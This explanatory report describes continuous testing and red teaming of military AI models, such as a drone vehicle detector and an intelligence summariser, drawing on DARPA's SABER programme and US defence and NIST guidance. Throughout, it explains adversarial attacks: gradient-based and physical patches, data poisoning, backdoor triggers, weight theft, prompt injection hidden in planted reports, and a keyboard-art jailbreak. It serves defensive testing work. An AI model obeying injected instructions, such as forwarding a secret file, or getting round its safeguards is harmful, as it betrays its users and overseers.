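# Continuous Testing and Red Teaming of Military AI Models Against Adversarial Attack

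## Military AI models and how they are tested

Armed forces use AI models to recognise targets, steer vehicles, summarise intelligence and advise commanders. Developers train an AI model by showing it many examples and adjusting it until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing rules for it to follow as they would for a conventional program. Opponents have an interest in making these models fail. Developers and military testers use continuous testing and red teaming to try to find failures before opponents do, repair them, and check again whenever the model, its surroundings or the opponent has changed.

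One example of a military AI model is a vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone. It marks whatever it classes as a truck, tank or launcher in the camera images, and an operator some kilometres away decides what to do. The detector fails if it labels a tank under a printed sheet as a bush. Another example is a language model in a headquarters that summarises forty intelligence reports about a border district in one page for a commander. It fails if a sentence planted in one of the reports distorts the summary, or if the summary leaves out the most important report.

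Both examples are imaginary, but similar systems are in use. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also known as the Department of War since September 2025) set up the Maven project in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, it had passed 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

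The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives a wider count in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. According to Pentagon officials cited there, the department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI, so one model may serve several. The cases that the auditors examined included automatic target recognition, AI agents and, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a counter-camouflage weapon. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed, so testers can expect to receive more models and to receive them sooner.

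### Models, systems and kinds of test

The detector is a model, while the drone is an AI-enabled system that also includes the camera, radio link, flight software, airframe and operator. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) uses almost the same example. It announces a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In its example, sensors collect data, a store holds them, developers train and package a model, and further software delivers it to the drone. An adversary may gain access at any of these stages.

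Specialists who each examine one part of a system can miss problems that arise between the parts. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes two reviews but remains unsafe. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws but doesn't check whether a slightly altered input could mislead the model. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that a printed pattern in front of its camera could make it swerve.

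Verification checks that a model or system meets its written specification. If a detector's contract requires a certain detection rate on images kept back from training, verification means running the detector on those images and measuring the rate. Validation checks that the model or system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A detector that meets its contract can still be useless over a snow-covered forest. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detection, training will penalize missed attacks but not false alarms. The resulting sensor might pass verification but fail validation because it raises so many false alarms that no unit can work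 with it.

Tests also differ in when they take place and who takes part. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, and they use the results to revise the design. Operational testing has typical users operate the whole system against a simulated enemy, in conditions close to real use. For the summariser, staff officers would work under time pressure with a mixture of good, outdated and planted reports.

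Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs are disturbed, whether accidentally or deliberately. Testers usually measure it by comparing the model's outputs for representative inputs with its outputs for slightly altered versions of them. Resilience is how well the whole system limits the damage and recovers after the model fails. The Department of Defense treats much of this under the heading of "system robustness". A headquarters can be resilient even if the model that summarises its reports is fragile, provided analysts habitually check the original reports before anyone acts on a summary.

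Engineers can also build in resilience through runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when the AI model approaches a safety limit, for instance when the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data. Testers must then also check that the monitor detects problems in real time, that the switch happens soon enough, and that the fallback can carry out the mission.

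### Red teams

A red team plays the adversary and tries to make a system fail, so that its faults are found before a real enemy can find them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a table-top war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators attacked classified systems as an intruder would. AI developers adopted it late, and when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted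 the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

Majumdar and his co-authors think AI red teaming has become narrower than the older practice, which questioned a whole plan and its assumptions. AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. A narrow red team would feed the summariser doctored reports and record its output. A broader one would also ask who could slip a report into the pile and whether a commander would notice a bad summary.

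Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, treats red teaming as part of established testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Ordinary tests measure performance against a known standard, while red teams search for faults that no existing test covers. The faults they find can then be turned into tests. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on US Air Force testing, recommends checking systems against the threats that red teams have uncovered. The Pentagon has a full sequence of red-team phases for conventional computer security, from the first requirements to a mock attack on the finished system. Bastian, the SABER programme's manager, told prospective contractors in a March 2025 presentation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that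 no such sequence existed for AI.

### Why nobody can test every case

Testers of conventional equipment rarely try every case either. They measure performance at a spread of test points and assume that performance between those points lies between the measurements. This works for aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physicists can predict the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook gives several reasons why the method fails for trained models.

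Military AI models are unpredictable in practice, because no theory indicates the conditions under which their behavior will change sharply. They are also sensitive to small changes in input. An object detector may find a truck in one frame and lose it in the next, after a shift in light that no human would notice. Since testers can never recreate an image exactly, they may be unable to reproduce the failure. Inspecting a model's internals is of limited help, because vision models can have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers and language models many billions, and these numbers mostly have no meaning that an engineer can read.

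The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and a drone's camera produces far larger images in colour. Finally, the model's behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. If those data included few vehicles under netting, the detector may perform poorly on them, and a test set drawn from the same collection will contain few examples that could reveal the weakness.

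For these reasons the Department of Defense advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average from a well-spread sample of cases. Red teams search for the worst cases, using the result of each trial to decide what to try next. The distinction matters more in war than in most civilian uses. If a detector finds 98 of 100 vehicles in a fair sample, its average performance is good, but an enemy who learns to reproduce the conditions of the two misses can hide all of his vehicles.

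Spring and Bawa doubt that any of this sets AI apart. They argue that ordinary software is also unpredictable. In the 1980s, a timing fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths, and such faults are hard to reproduce. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker control of NGINX, a popular web server. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for proving non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs. They conclude that AI requires some adaptation of existing methods but not a drastically different approach.

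Those who treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming are probably right about how to organise testing, but AI models differ from other software more in how they are repaired. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which takes the same view of red teaming, notes that a common software vulnerability is a specific mistake, such as a missing check on input, while the cause of an AI failure is often hard to establish. A programmer can add the missing check. When a detector overlooks a tank, nobody can point to the line of code responsible, so the developers retrain the model, and the new version may get things wrong that the old one got right.

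### Why one test before release is not enough

Retraining is the first reason to keep testing. Developers update a detector as new imagery comes in, and some systems go on learning while in operation. A language model may be replaced entirely by another. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT underwent months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, but test results for one of these models are a poor guide to how another would handle a planted report. Testers therefore rerun old tests on each new version to check that old faults have not returned. For models that keep learning, this regression testing has to cover the worst cases as well as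 the average.

The environment changes even if the model stays the same. A detector trained on summer images encounters snow, a lens gets scratched, or the other side fields a vehicle that was not in the training data. Kapusta and colleagues call such gradual changes drift, whether they arise in the incoming data or in ageing hardware. Drift can make last year's test results misleading even if nobody intends any harm.

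Adversaries intend harm, and they learn. Enemy troops notice which nets and decoys work against a drone and tell others, and researchers regularly publish new methods of attack. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) collected 164 attacks from about a decade of literature, covering only attacks on image classifiers by attackers without inside knowledge of the model. A red team that uses only the methods known when it was founded will soon be testing against outdated attacks, which is why DARPA wants SABER's team to take up new techniques continuously. Kapusta and colleagues conclude more generally that any declaration that a system is fit for use should hold only as long as somebody keeps re-checking it, at intervals or after particular events.

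### What the attacker knows

The danger of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In its *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA promises experiments at four levels of access to the model.

| Access level | What the attacker has | Against the drone's detector | Against the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The complete model, including its internal numbers | The enemy recovers a crashed drone and copies the model from it | A thief or an insider passes on the model files |
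| Grey-box | Part of that knowledge | The enemy knows which public detector the developers adapted | The enemy knows which public language model lies underneath |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | The enemy gets hold of a locked copy and tries pictures on it | The enemy gets hold of a user's account |
| Hidden-box | No view even of the outputs | The enemy has only ever seen the drone fly past | The enemy plants text in public sources and never sees a summary |

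White-box attackers can calculate how each small change to an image would shift the model's output, and choose the most damaging one. HEART Library's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, the documentation for a robustness-testing toolkit, calls this the worst case for the defender, though such attacks can still fail. Grey-box attackers vary widely in how much they know. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, includes attackers who know only the public model the developers started from. Many military users of commercial language models should probably assume that attackers know at least that much.

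A black-box attacker has to work by trial and error, sending the model an image, noting the answer, then altering the image and sending it again. An attack is harder the more attempts it needs, and each attempt may arouse suspicion. The attack is easier if the model returns a confidence score for every class instead of only a label, because the attacker can tell from the scores whether the last change helped.

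Hidden-box attackers get no answers from the target model. Academic authors call a similar situation "no-box", which *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines strictly as one where the attacker has neither the training data nor the model's outputs, only some samples that the target probably classifies correctly. Attackers in this position usually build or borrow a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the target. Suya and colleagues rate the setting in which the attacker cannot query the target as the hardest.

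Much of the published research assumes white-box access and direct control over the model's inputs, which DARPA considers a poor guide to what an enemy could do in the field. It is still a sensible starting point for testers, because a detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything should withstand one who knows less. But an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, is hard to interpret unless the attacker's level of access is reported with it. Suya and colleagues found that one published attack's reported lead over an older method disappeared once they gave the older method the same access.

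## How an adversary can make a military model misbehave

An adversary who attacks a military model usually wants it to make a particular mistake. Troops who want to move a tank unnoticed need the other side's drone detector to miss it. If they want the other side to waste missiles, they need the detector to mistake painted plywood for a launcher.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what they damage. Attacks on integrity make the model give outputs that suit the attacker. Attacks on availability keep users from getting timely and reliable service, and attacks on privacy extract information about the model or its training data. For language models and other generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the developers' restrictions.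 The kinds of misbehaviour that matter most to armed forces fit these categories fairly well.

| What the attacker wants | Example | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | The detector labels a tank as a bush | Integrity |
| False target | The detector reports a plywood launcher as real | Integrity |
| Wrong identity | The detector labels an ambulance as a troop carrier | Integrity |
| Slowed vehicle | A driverless truck stops because its model classes a shadow as a ditch | Integrity of the model, availability of the truck |
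| Leaked information | The summariser repeats a secret passage to somebody without clearance | Privacy |
| Unauthorised action | An AI agent forwards a file that no user asked it to send | Integrity, often privacy too |
| Lost trust | Operators switch the detector off after too many false alarms | Availability |

In one exercise, the red team in DARPA's SABER programme tries to lower the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle. In another, it tries to make a drone's reconnaissance and strike missions fail. Bastian outlines how corrupted sensor data can slow a vehicle whose engine and brakes work properly. The data first distort the vehicle's estimate of its position and its map of the ground. The software that uses these to judge which ground is passable and plan the route then makes errors too, and the vehicle slows down.

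Lost trust is harder to study because it depends on people. DARPA intends to judge the red team partly by how much it degrades the decisions of the system's human supervisor. In 2023 the National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

### Small changes calculated from the model

In an evasion attack, the adversary changes what the model receives at the time of use so that it gives a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a simple way to calculate such a change, the fast gradient sign method:

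x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, stored as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for that picture. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each number in the list, positive if raising that number slightly would increase the loss and negative if lowering it would. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1. The adversary then moves every number by the same small step, ε, in the direction that increases the loss, which produces the altered picture x'.

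Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker does a similar calculation but keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "bush", the attacker measures the loss against that label and adjusts the picture to reduce it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. In the best-known example, a model labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change about as large as the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

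Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the total by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.03, because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness. A detector that works well with a grainy camera may therefore still fail against a calculated pattern, and testers who only add random noise will not find the fault.

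The method is fast, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it does not look for the smallest change that would work. Attackers get better results by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each. A larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but also makes the change easier for people to see, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

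Attackers without white-box access can estimate a model's gradient by querying it, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks calculated on a substitute model often work on the target too, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Detectors are harder to attack than models that assign one label to a whole picture, because the attacker has to defeat many overlapping candidate boxes of different sizes.

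### Why a patch has to work from many angles

The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the picture. Troops hiding a tank can't edit the drone's pictures, but they can cover the tank with a printed pattern. The drone then photographs the pattern from changing heights and directions, in sun or rain, through a lens and sensor that add distortions. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) adds that the pattern may be partly covered or bent out of shape. A pattern calculated for one exact picture usually stops working after such changes. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), this fragility led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a threat at all.

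Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered them by putting the changing conditions into the calculation. The attacker chooses a range T of transformations, such as rotations, distances, levels of light and camera noise, and looks for the pattern x' that maximises the average, over transformations t drawn from T, of

log P(y | t(x')) − λ·d(t(x'), t(x))

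P(y | t(x')) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y when it receives the transformed pattern. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x under the same transformation, and λ sets the weight the attacker gives that difference. At each step the computer draws a few new transformations, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern a little. Athalye and his co-authors also modelled the colour errors of their 3D printer, and printed a toy turtle that a standard model labelled as a rifle in most photographs, whatever the viewpoint.

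An adversarial pattern generally has to differ more from the original to work under a wider range of conditions. A pattern that must tolerate only small rotations needs less change than one that must tolerate rotation, movement and changes of size together. A patch meant to work in all weather and at all heights may end up garish, which is a serious drawback for the attacker if an analyst studies every image, but a minor one if people look only at the images the detector has flagged.

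Military vehicles may also carry several kinds of sensor. SABER's ground vehicle will probably have optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. A printed colour pattern may not affect a thermal camera, and DARPA tells prospective contractors that the red team must consider effects on several sensors.

### Decoys, camouflage and interference with sensors

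Adversaries can also deceive a model without any calculation. Camouflage makes a real target look like its surroundings or hides the features the model relies on, while a decoy displays those features where there is no target. A slide by Bastian shows a target, a decoy and a camouflaged vehicle side by side as possible challenges for a model that recognises targets in infrared images. To convince such a model, a decoy needs the right heat as well as the right shape.

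Crude methods deserve attention because real attackers seem to favour them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 built to evade it. The makers of those pages had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. This evidence comes from web fraud, not war, but soldiers in the field have even less opportunity to compute gradients. A red team that tests only optimised patterns would miss the attacks that an ordinary unit can improvise.

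An adversary can interfere with the sensors that supply a model's input. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across the image. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists an attack that exploits this rolling shutter effect. Bastian suggests that emissions aimed at several sensors at once could produce the kind of subtle changes that evasion attacks need.

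An adversary can combine such interference with jamming. Engineers give drones more autonomy partly so that they can finish a mission after the enemy has jammed the link to the operator, but this makes the drones more dependent on their models when nobody can correct them. In the drone exercise Bastian describes, the red team may first cut off human control and then manipulate the data that the onboard AI relies on.

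### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning takes place before the model is in use. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the developers train a fault into the model. A simple method is to mislabel pictures, but attackers who cannot change the labels can alter the pictures instead.

Poisoning that ruins a detector's performance on all inputs is fairly easy to catch, because its scores fall sharply in ordinary tests. An attacker can avoid detection by damaging performance only on inputs that share some feature, such as vehicles in wet forest. Vassilev and colleagues call this subpopulation poisoning. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the smaller the group, the fewer poisoned examples the attack requires. They also cite a proof showing that any defence against it can achieve only so much.

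In Bastian's military example, an intruder gets into the data store that developers use to retrain an autonomous vehicle's perception models. The intruder alters the data so that the new model performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges. Suppose that 4 per cent of the test images show wet forest, and that the poisoned model detects 40 per cent of the obstacles there, down from 90 per cent. The overall score falls by only two points, which testers might mistake for an ordinary side effect of retraining. If the range has no wet forest, the score doesn't fall at all. Testers have a better chance of noticing the problem if they report a separate score for each environment where the vehicle may have to fight. They also have to protect the test data. The National Academies warn that an adversary who can alter the test data too can leave the decisive conditions untested.

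An adversary can poison a model without breaking into any system, because developers who retrain a detector on imagery from the front are training it partly on scenes the enemy has arranged. If enemy crews consistently drape their vehicles in a certain way when drones are overhead, and the people who label the images overlook those vehicles, the next version learns to treat them as background. The National Academies consider it an inherent trade-off that retraining on operational data keeps a model up to date but lets the adversary influence it.

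The attacker has to wait, however, and the attack may fail because developers discard the doctored images, correct the labels or don't retrain in time. DARPA does not promise SABER's contractors that the defending team will train on their poisoned data, though it does plan to test poisoned data pipelines.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the earliest published version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class of their choice. The trained model still labelled normal pictures correctly, but it put any picture containing the patch into the attackers' class. For the drone's detector, the trigger might be a symbol painted on a turret, and the attackers' chosen answer might be "no vehicle here".

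Vassilev and colleagues describe many later refinements to backdoor attacks. Sunglasses, earrings and natural-looking reflections have served as triggers, which makes suspicious training pictures harder to spot. Some backdoors survive when another developer retrains the model's last few layers on clean data, so a backdoor in a public model may persist when armed forces adapt it for military use.

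To exploit a backdoor planted with poisoned data, an attacker must influence the model during training and later show it the trigger. But the backdoor is almost invisible to ordinary tests. The National Academies conclude that testing every possible trigger is intractable, and recommend making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the model for lapses while it operates. Testers can check such a monitor by planting their own backdoor and triggering it. Backdoors are also hard to detect in theory, because without some assumption about the attack, they are indistinguishable from natural features of the data. A model learns to link a painted symbol with "no vehicle" in the same way that it learns to link tracks and a turret with "tank".

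### Stealing the model to prepare a later attack

Stealing a model's weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training, can help an enemy prepare attacks, though the theft itself does not change the model's behaviour. With the weights, an enemy who had previously only watched the drone fly past can calculate gradients, try thousands of patterns and use only those that work in the field. None of these trials involves the real system, so the defender has no failed attempts to notice. Bastian counts such theft as part of SABER's task because it can improve later attacks.

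Attackers can learn useful things about a model without copying all of it. With enough of its answers, they can train an imitation. Researchers have done this with a commercial email filter and used what they learned from the imitation to get past the real product. Other queries can reveal what was in the training data. The National Academies note that seeing the training and test sets, even without altering them, helps an adversary find inputs on which the model will fail. For example, an enemy who learns that the detector's training pictures include no snow-covered vehicles could move its vehicles when they are covered in snow, because the detector is more likely to miss them.

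### Hidden instructions for language models

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model is given to process. When an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports, the model receives the request and the reports as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material. A sentence in a planted report might instruct the model to leave out troop movements near a certain bridge. The attacker doesn't need access to the headquarters, only a reason to expect that the planted report will be among those given to the model.

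Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under availability, integrity and privacy. The possible damage depends on what the developers have connected to the model. A model that only summarises text can produce a bad summary. An agent that can search databases, browse the web or run commands might send the contents of a secret file to an outside address.

Someone with a user account can also attack directly, through the wording of a request. In one published case, a chatbot refused requests containing a forbidden word but complied when people drew the word with keyboard characters.

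SABER will not test any of this, because DARPA has limited the programme to models that classify and interpret sensor data. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies were already red-teaming language models but were neglecting the older kinds of model in battlefield systems. Dividing the work this way may be sensible, but someone still has to test systems that combine language models with these older kinds.

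### From access to effect

Each of these attacks depends on getting something to the right place, whether a printed sheet, a false label or a sentence. Bastian uses "AI attack effect" for a manipulation of a model's output that degrades or disables the system, and "AI attack vector" for the method that causes it. An AI kill chain is the sequence of steps, through one or more vectors, that leads to the effect. In one possible chain, an intruder copies the detector's weights from a contractor's server, specialists use them to calculate a pattern, a workshop prints it on tarpaulins, and crews spread these over their tanks before the drone arrives. The chain fails if any step fails, for instance if the contractor has installed a new model in the meantime.

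SABER's red team has to build such chains from the beginning, without passwords, an advance copy of the weights, or sensors that someone has already tampered with. The attack must also achieve its final effect through the AI. Altering a vehicle's model so that it steers badly counts as an AI attack effect, but seizing the steering directly is an ordinary cyberattack, which the programme excludes.

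Bastian identifies eight weak points in a typical system. Adversaries can arrange the surroundings in which sensors gather training data, manipulate the sensors themselves, corrupt the link between the sensors and the data store, or break into the store. They can also alter the trained model directly. Once the model is in use, they can degrade the data it receives, probe it for information about itself or its training data, or place a patch or backdoor trigger in front of the camera. If developers retrain the model on what the system records, an adversary who manipulates a scene may both fool the current model and damage its successor.

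### What the attacks cost and what a defender might notice

DARPA will vary the stealth of attacks in its exercises and count computing power among the resources they require. The following comparison of time and money is a rough estimate based on how each attack works. Firm figures are scarce because, as Bastian observes, most experiments leave out how the attacker gained access, which may be the most expensive step.

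| Attack | Access needed | Time and money | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated patch | The model or a good substitute, and a place in the camera's view | Specialists and trials at first, then cheap copies | An odd pattern, or sensors that disagree |
| Decoys and camouflage | A place in the camera's view | Materials and labour for each object | Wrong heat, wrong shadows, no movement |
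| Sensor interference | Equipment within reach of the sensor | Special equipment, and people at risk near the target | Unusual emissions or damaged images |
| Data poisoning | The training data, through intrusion or staged scenes | Possibly months, until the next retraining | Strange labels, or a low score in one environment |
| Backdoor | The training data or the model, and later a way to show the trigger | As for poisoning, with little extra for the trigger | Very little until the trigger appears |
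| Theft of weights | A network, an insider or captured equipment | Often a long intrusion, which makes later attacks cheaper | Traces of the intrusion, but not the work that follows |
| Prompt injection | Any text that the model will process | Very little for each attempt | The planted sentence, if somebody checks the original |

The National Academies doubt that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model would be practical against the Air Force's protected systems, and they suspect that ordinary attacks on software and networks may be the larger danger. But they also acknowledge that attacks developed on an accessible model can work on a protected one. Camouflage and planted text require no break-in. DARPA's *GARD*, the page of an earlier research programme on defences, describes a trend towards attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target.

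Little is known about how well whole chains of attack work in the field. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine the methods. DARPA is paying contractors to find out. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for work on SABER. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

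## How a continuous test cycle works

A full test cycle runs from freezing one version of a model to deciding when to test again. Suppose, for example, nobody yet knows that the seventh version of the imaginary drone detector misses tanks under a tarpaulin with a certain striped print, but only when the sun is low and the camera points steeply down. The detector's numbers are illustrative.

### Fixing the version and checking the data

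The testers first freeze everything that affects the result: the model's weights, the software that prepares the images, the score above which the detector reports a vehicle, and the compressed copy that runs on the drone. If any of these changes partway through, nobody can tell which version of the detector the results describe. Tests of other weapons have a similar problem. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the testing of major US systems, judged testing fully adequate for only 16 of the 26 systems assessed in the 2025 fiscal year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the shortfalls partly to tested systems that were not representative of the fielded ones.

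The testers next measure a baseline by running version 7 on 2,000 images that each contain one vehicle and 2,000 images of empty ground. The model finds 1,840 of the vehicles (92 per cent) and raises a false alarm on 60 of the empty scenes (3 per cent).

These figures mean little if the developers trained the detector on the same images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

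| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it, and nobody may use it to judge operational performance | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to tune its settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
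| Independent test | Testers judge how the model would perform in operations | Testers only |

The independent test set shares no items with the other three sets. It must represent real operations, include conditions that were absent from training, and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also describes how this set should become more comprehensive over time, although it lists that growth among things that testing "may include". Growth matters because each reported failure teaches the developers something about the hidden images, and after ten rounds a good score may partly reflect what they have learned.

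The testers also examine the training data. They relabel 500 images chosen at random and find ten wrong labels, which suggests an error rate of about 2 per cent. They notice that only 150 of the 50,000 training images show a vehicle under a tarpaulin. This gives them a reason to check how well the detector recognises covered vehicles, though it may have learned enough from other partly hidden vehicles.

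### Automated tests

Computers can run thousands of altered images through the detector overnight, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. It names three methods, including fuzz testing and differential testing. In fuzz testing, the computer generates random and unexpected inputs, such as images with missing rows. In differential testing, it gives the same inputs to similar programs and treats any difference in their outputs as a sign of a fault. Testers might use this method to compare the full detector with the compressed copy, because compression can change a model's behaviour.

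Combinatorial testing is for faults that appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose testers vary the vehicle's covering, the height of the sun, the camera angle, the type of ground and the distance, with four values for each. There are 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 contains every pair of values, such as a printed tarpaulin with low sun. If a fault depends on one or two of these conditions, those 16 tests will include the values that trigger it.

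The tarpaulin fault depends on three conditions. Any three conditions can combine in 4^3 = 64 ways, and the 16 tests cover only 16 of them, so the chance of including the combination that triggers the fault is one in four. In this example, the tests miss it. The testers could cover every combination of three conditions with a larger set of tests, but they could still miss a fault that depends on four.

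### The red-team campaign

Before the red team starts, it agrees with the testers on a goal, a level of access, a time limit and a definition of success. In this example, it has two weeks to get a tank past the drone using cheap materials. It has grey-box access because it knows which public detector the developers adapted. The team uses that detector to calculate several patterns, prints them on tarpaulins, and has the drone fly over a tank covered with them at different times of day. One pattern works in the evening when the camera points steeply down.

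The team then repeats the trial under those conditions with two comparisons.

| Tank | Missed in 200 passes | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under the printed tarpaulin | 140 | 70% |
| Under a plain tarpaulin | 40 | 20% |
| Uncovered | 16 | 8% |

The printed tarpaulin has an attack success rate of 70 per cent, but any tarpaulin would have hidden the tank in 20 per cent of passes, so the print itself accounts for the other 50 points. Without the comparisons, the developers might spend weeks on the pattern and neglect the misses that a plain tarpaulin also causes.

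A friendly tank is also an imperfect stand-in for an enemy one. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more movable replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the right reflectivity and coatings, and with the camouflage and decoys enemy crews typically use.

Live-fire tests under Manual 5000.101 must include data poisoning, extraction and interrogation (querying a model to obtain information from it) as well as evasion. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations to governments on test, evaluation, verification and validation, calls for red teams to challenge the assumptions behind a system's design and deployment as well as attack it. For the detector, a red team might ask why the plan assumes that a drone will see each tank only once.

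### Ranking the findings

The campaign reveals more flaws than the developers can fix at once. To rank them, the manual calls for risk assessments based on the mission, which must account for how likely the enemy is to use each attack. Suppose the red team has also found a digital pattern that makes the detector miss 99 per cent of tanks, but an enemy could use it only after breaking into the drone's video link. This attack would rank first by success rate, but it could rank lower in an assessment that considers how likely the enemy is to use it.

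A simple way to rank attacks is to multiply the likelihood of each attack by the number of additional vehicles it would hide. Out of 100 moving tanks, the detector would miss 8 anyway, and the tarpaulin would hide another 62. If the tarpaulin's likelihood of use is 40 per cent, the expected loss is about 25 tanks. The video attack would hide another 91, but if its likelihood is 2 per cent, the expected loss is only about 2. These likelihoods are guesses, so the testers should check how much they can change before the ranking changes. Here the ranking is fairly safe, because the video attack would overtake the tarpaulin only if its likelihood exceeded 27 per cent.

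### Five ways to repair the fault

Developers and commanders have several options, and they can combine them.

| Repair | Time needed | Effect on the tarpaulin fault | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Days to weeks | The model learns from images of covered tanks | It may get worse elsewhere, and new prints may still work |
| Input filtering | Days | Blurring or compressing the image weakens the print | Distant vehicles lose detail too, and an attacker can design a print that survives the filter |
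| Second sensor | Months or longer | A thermal camera may pick up the warm engine | Extra cost and weight, and more false alarms |
| Narrower permitted use | Immediate | Commanders stop relying on the detector in low sun | The enemy can move at exactly those hours |
| Rollback | Minutes to hours | None, if the previous version has the same fault | Faults repaired since then return |

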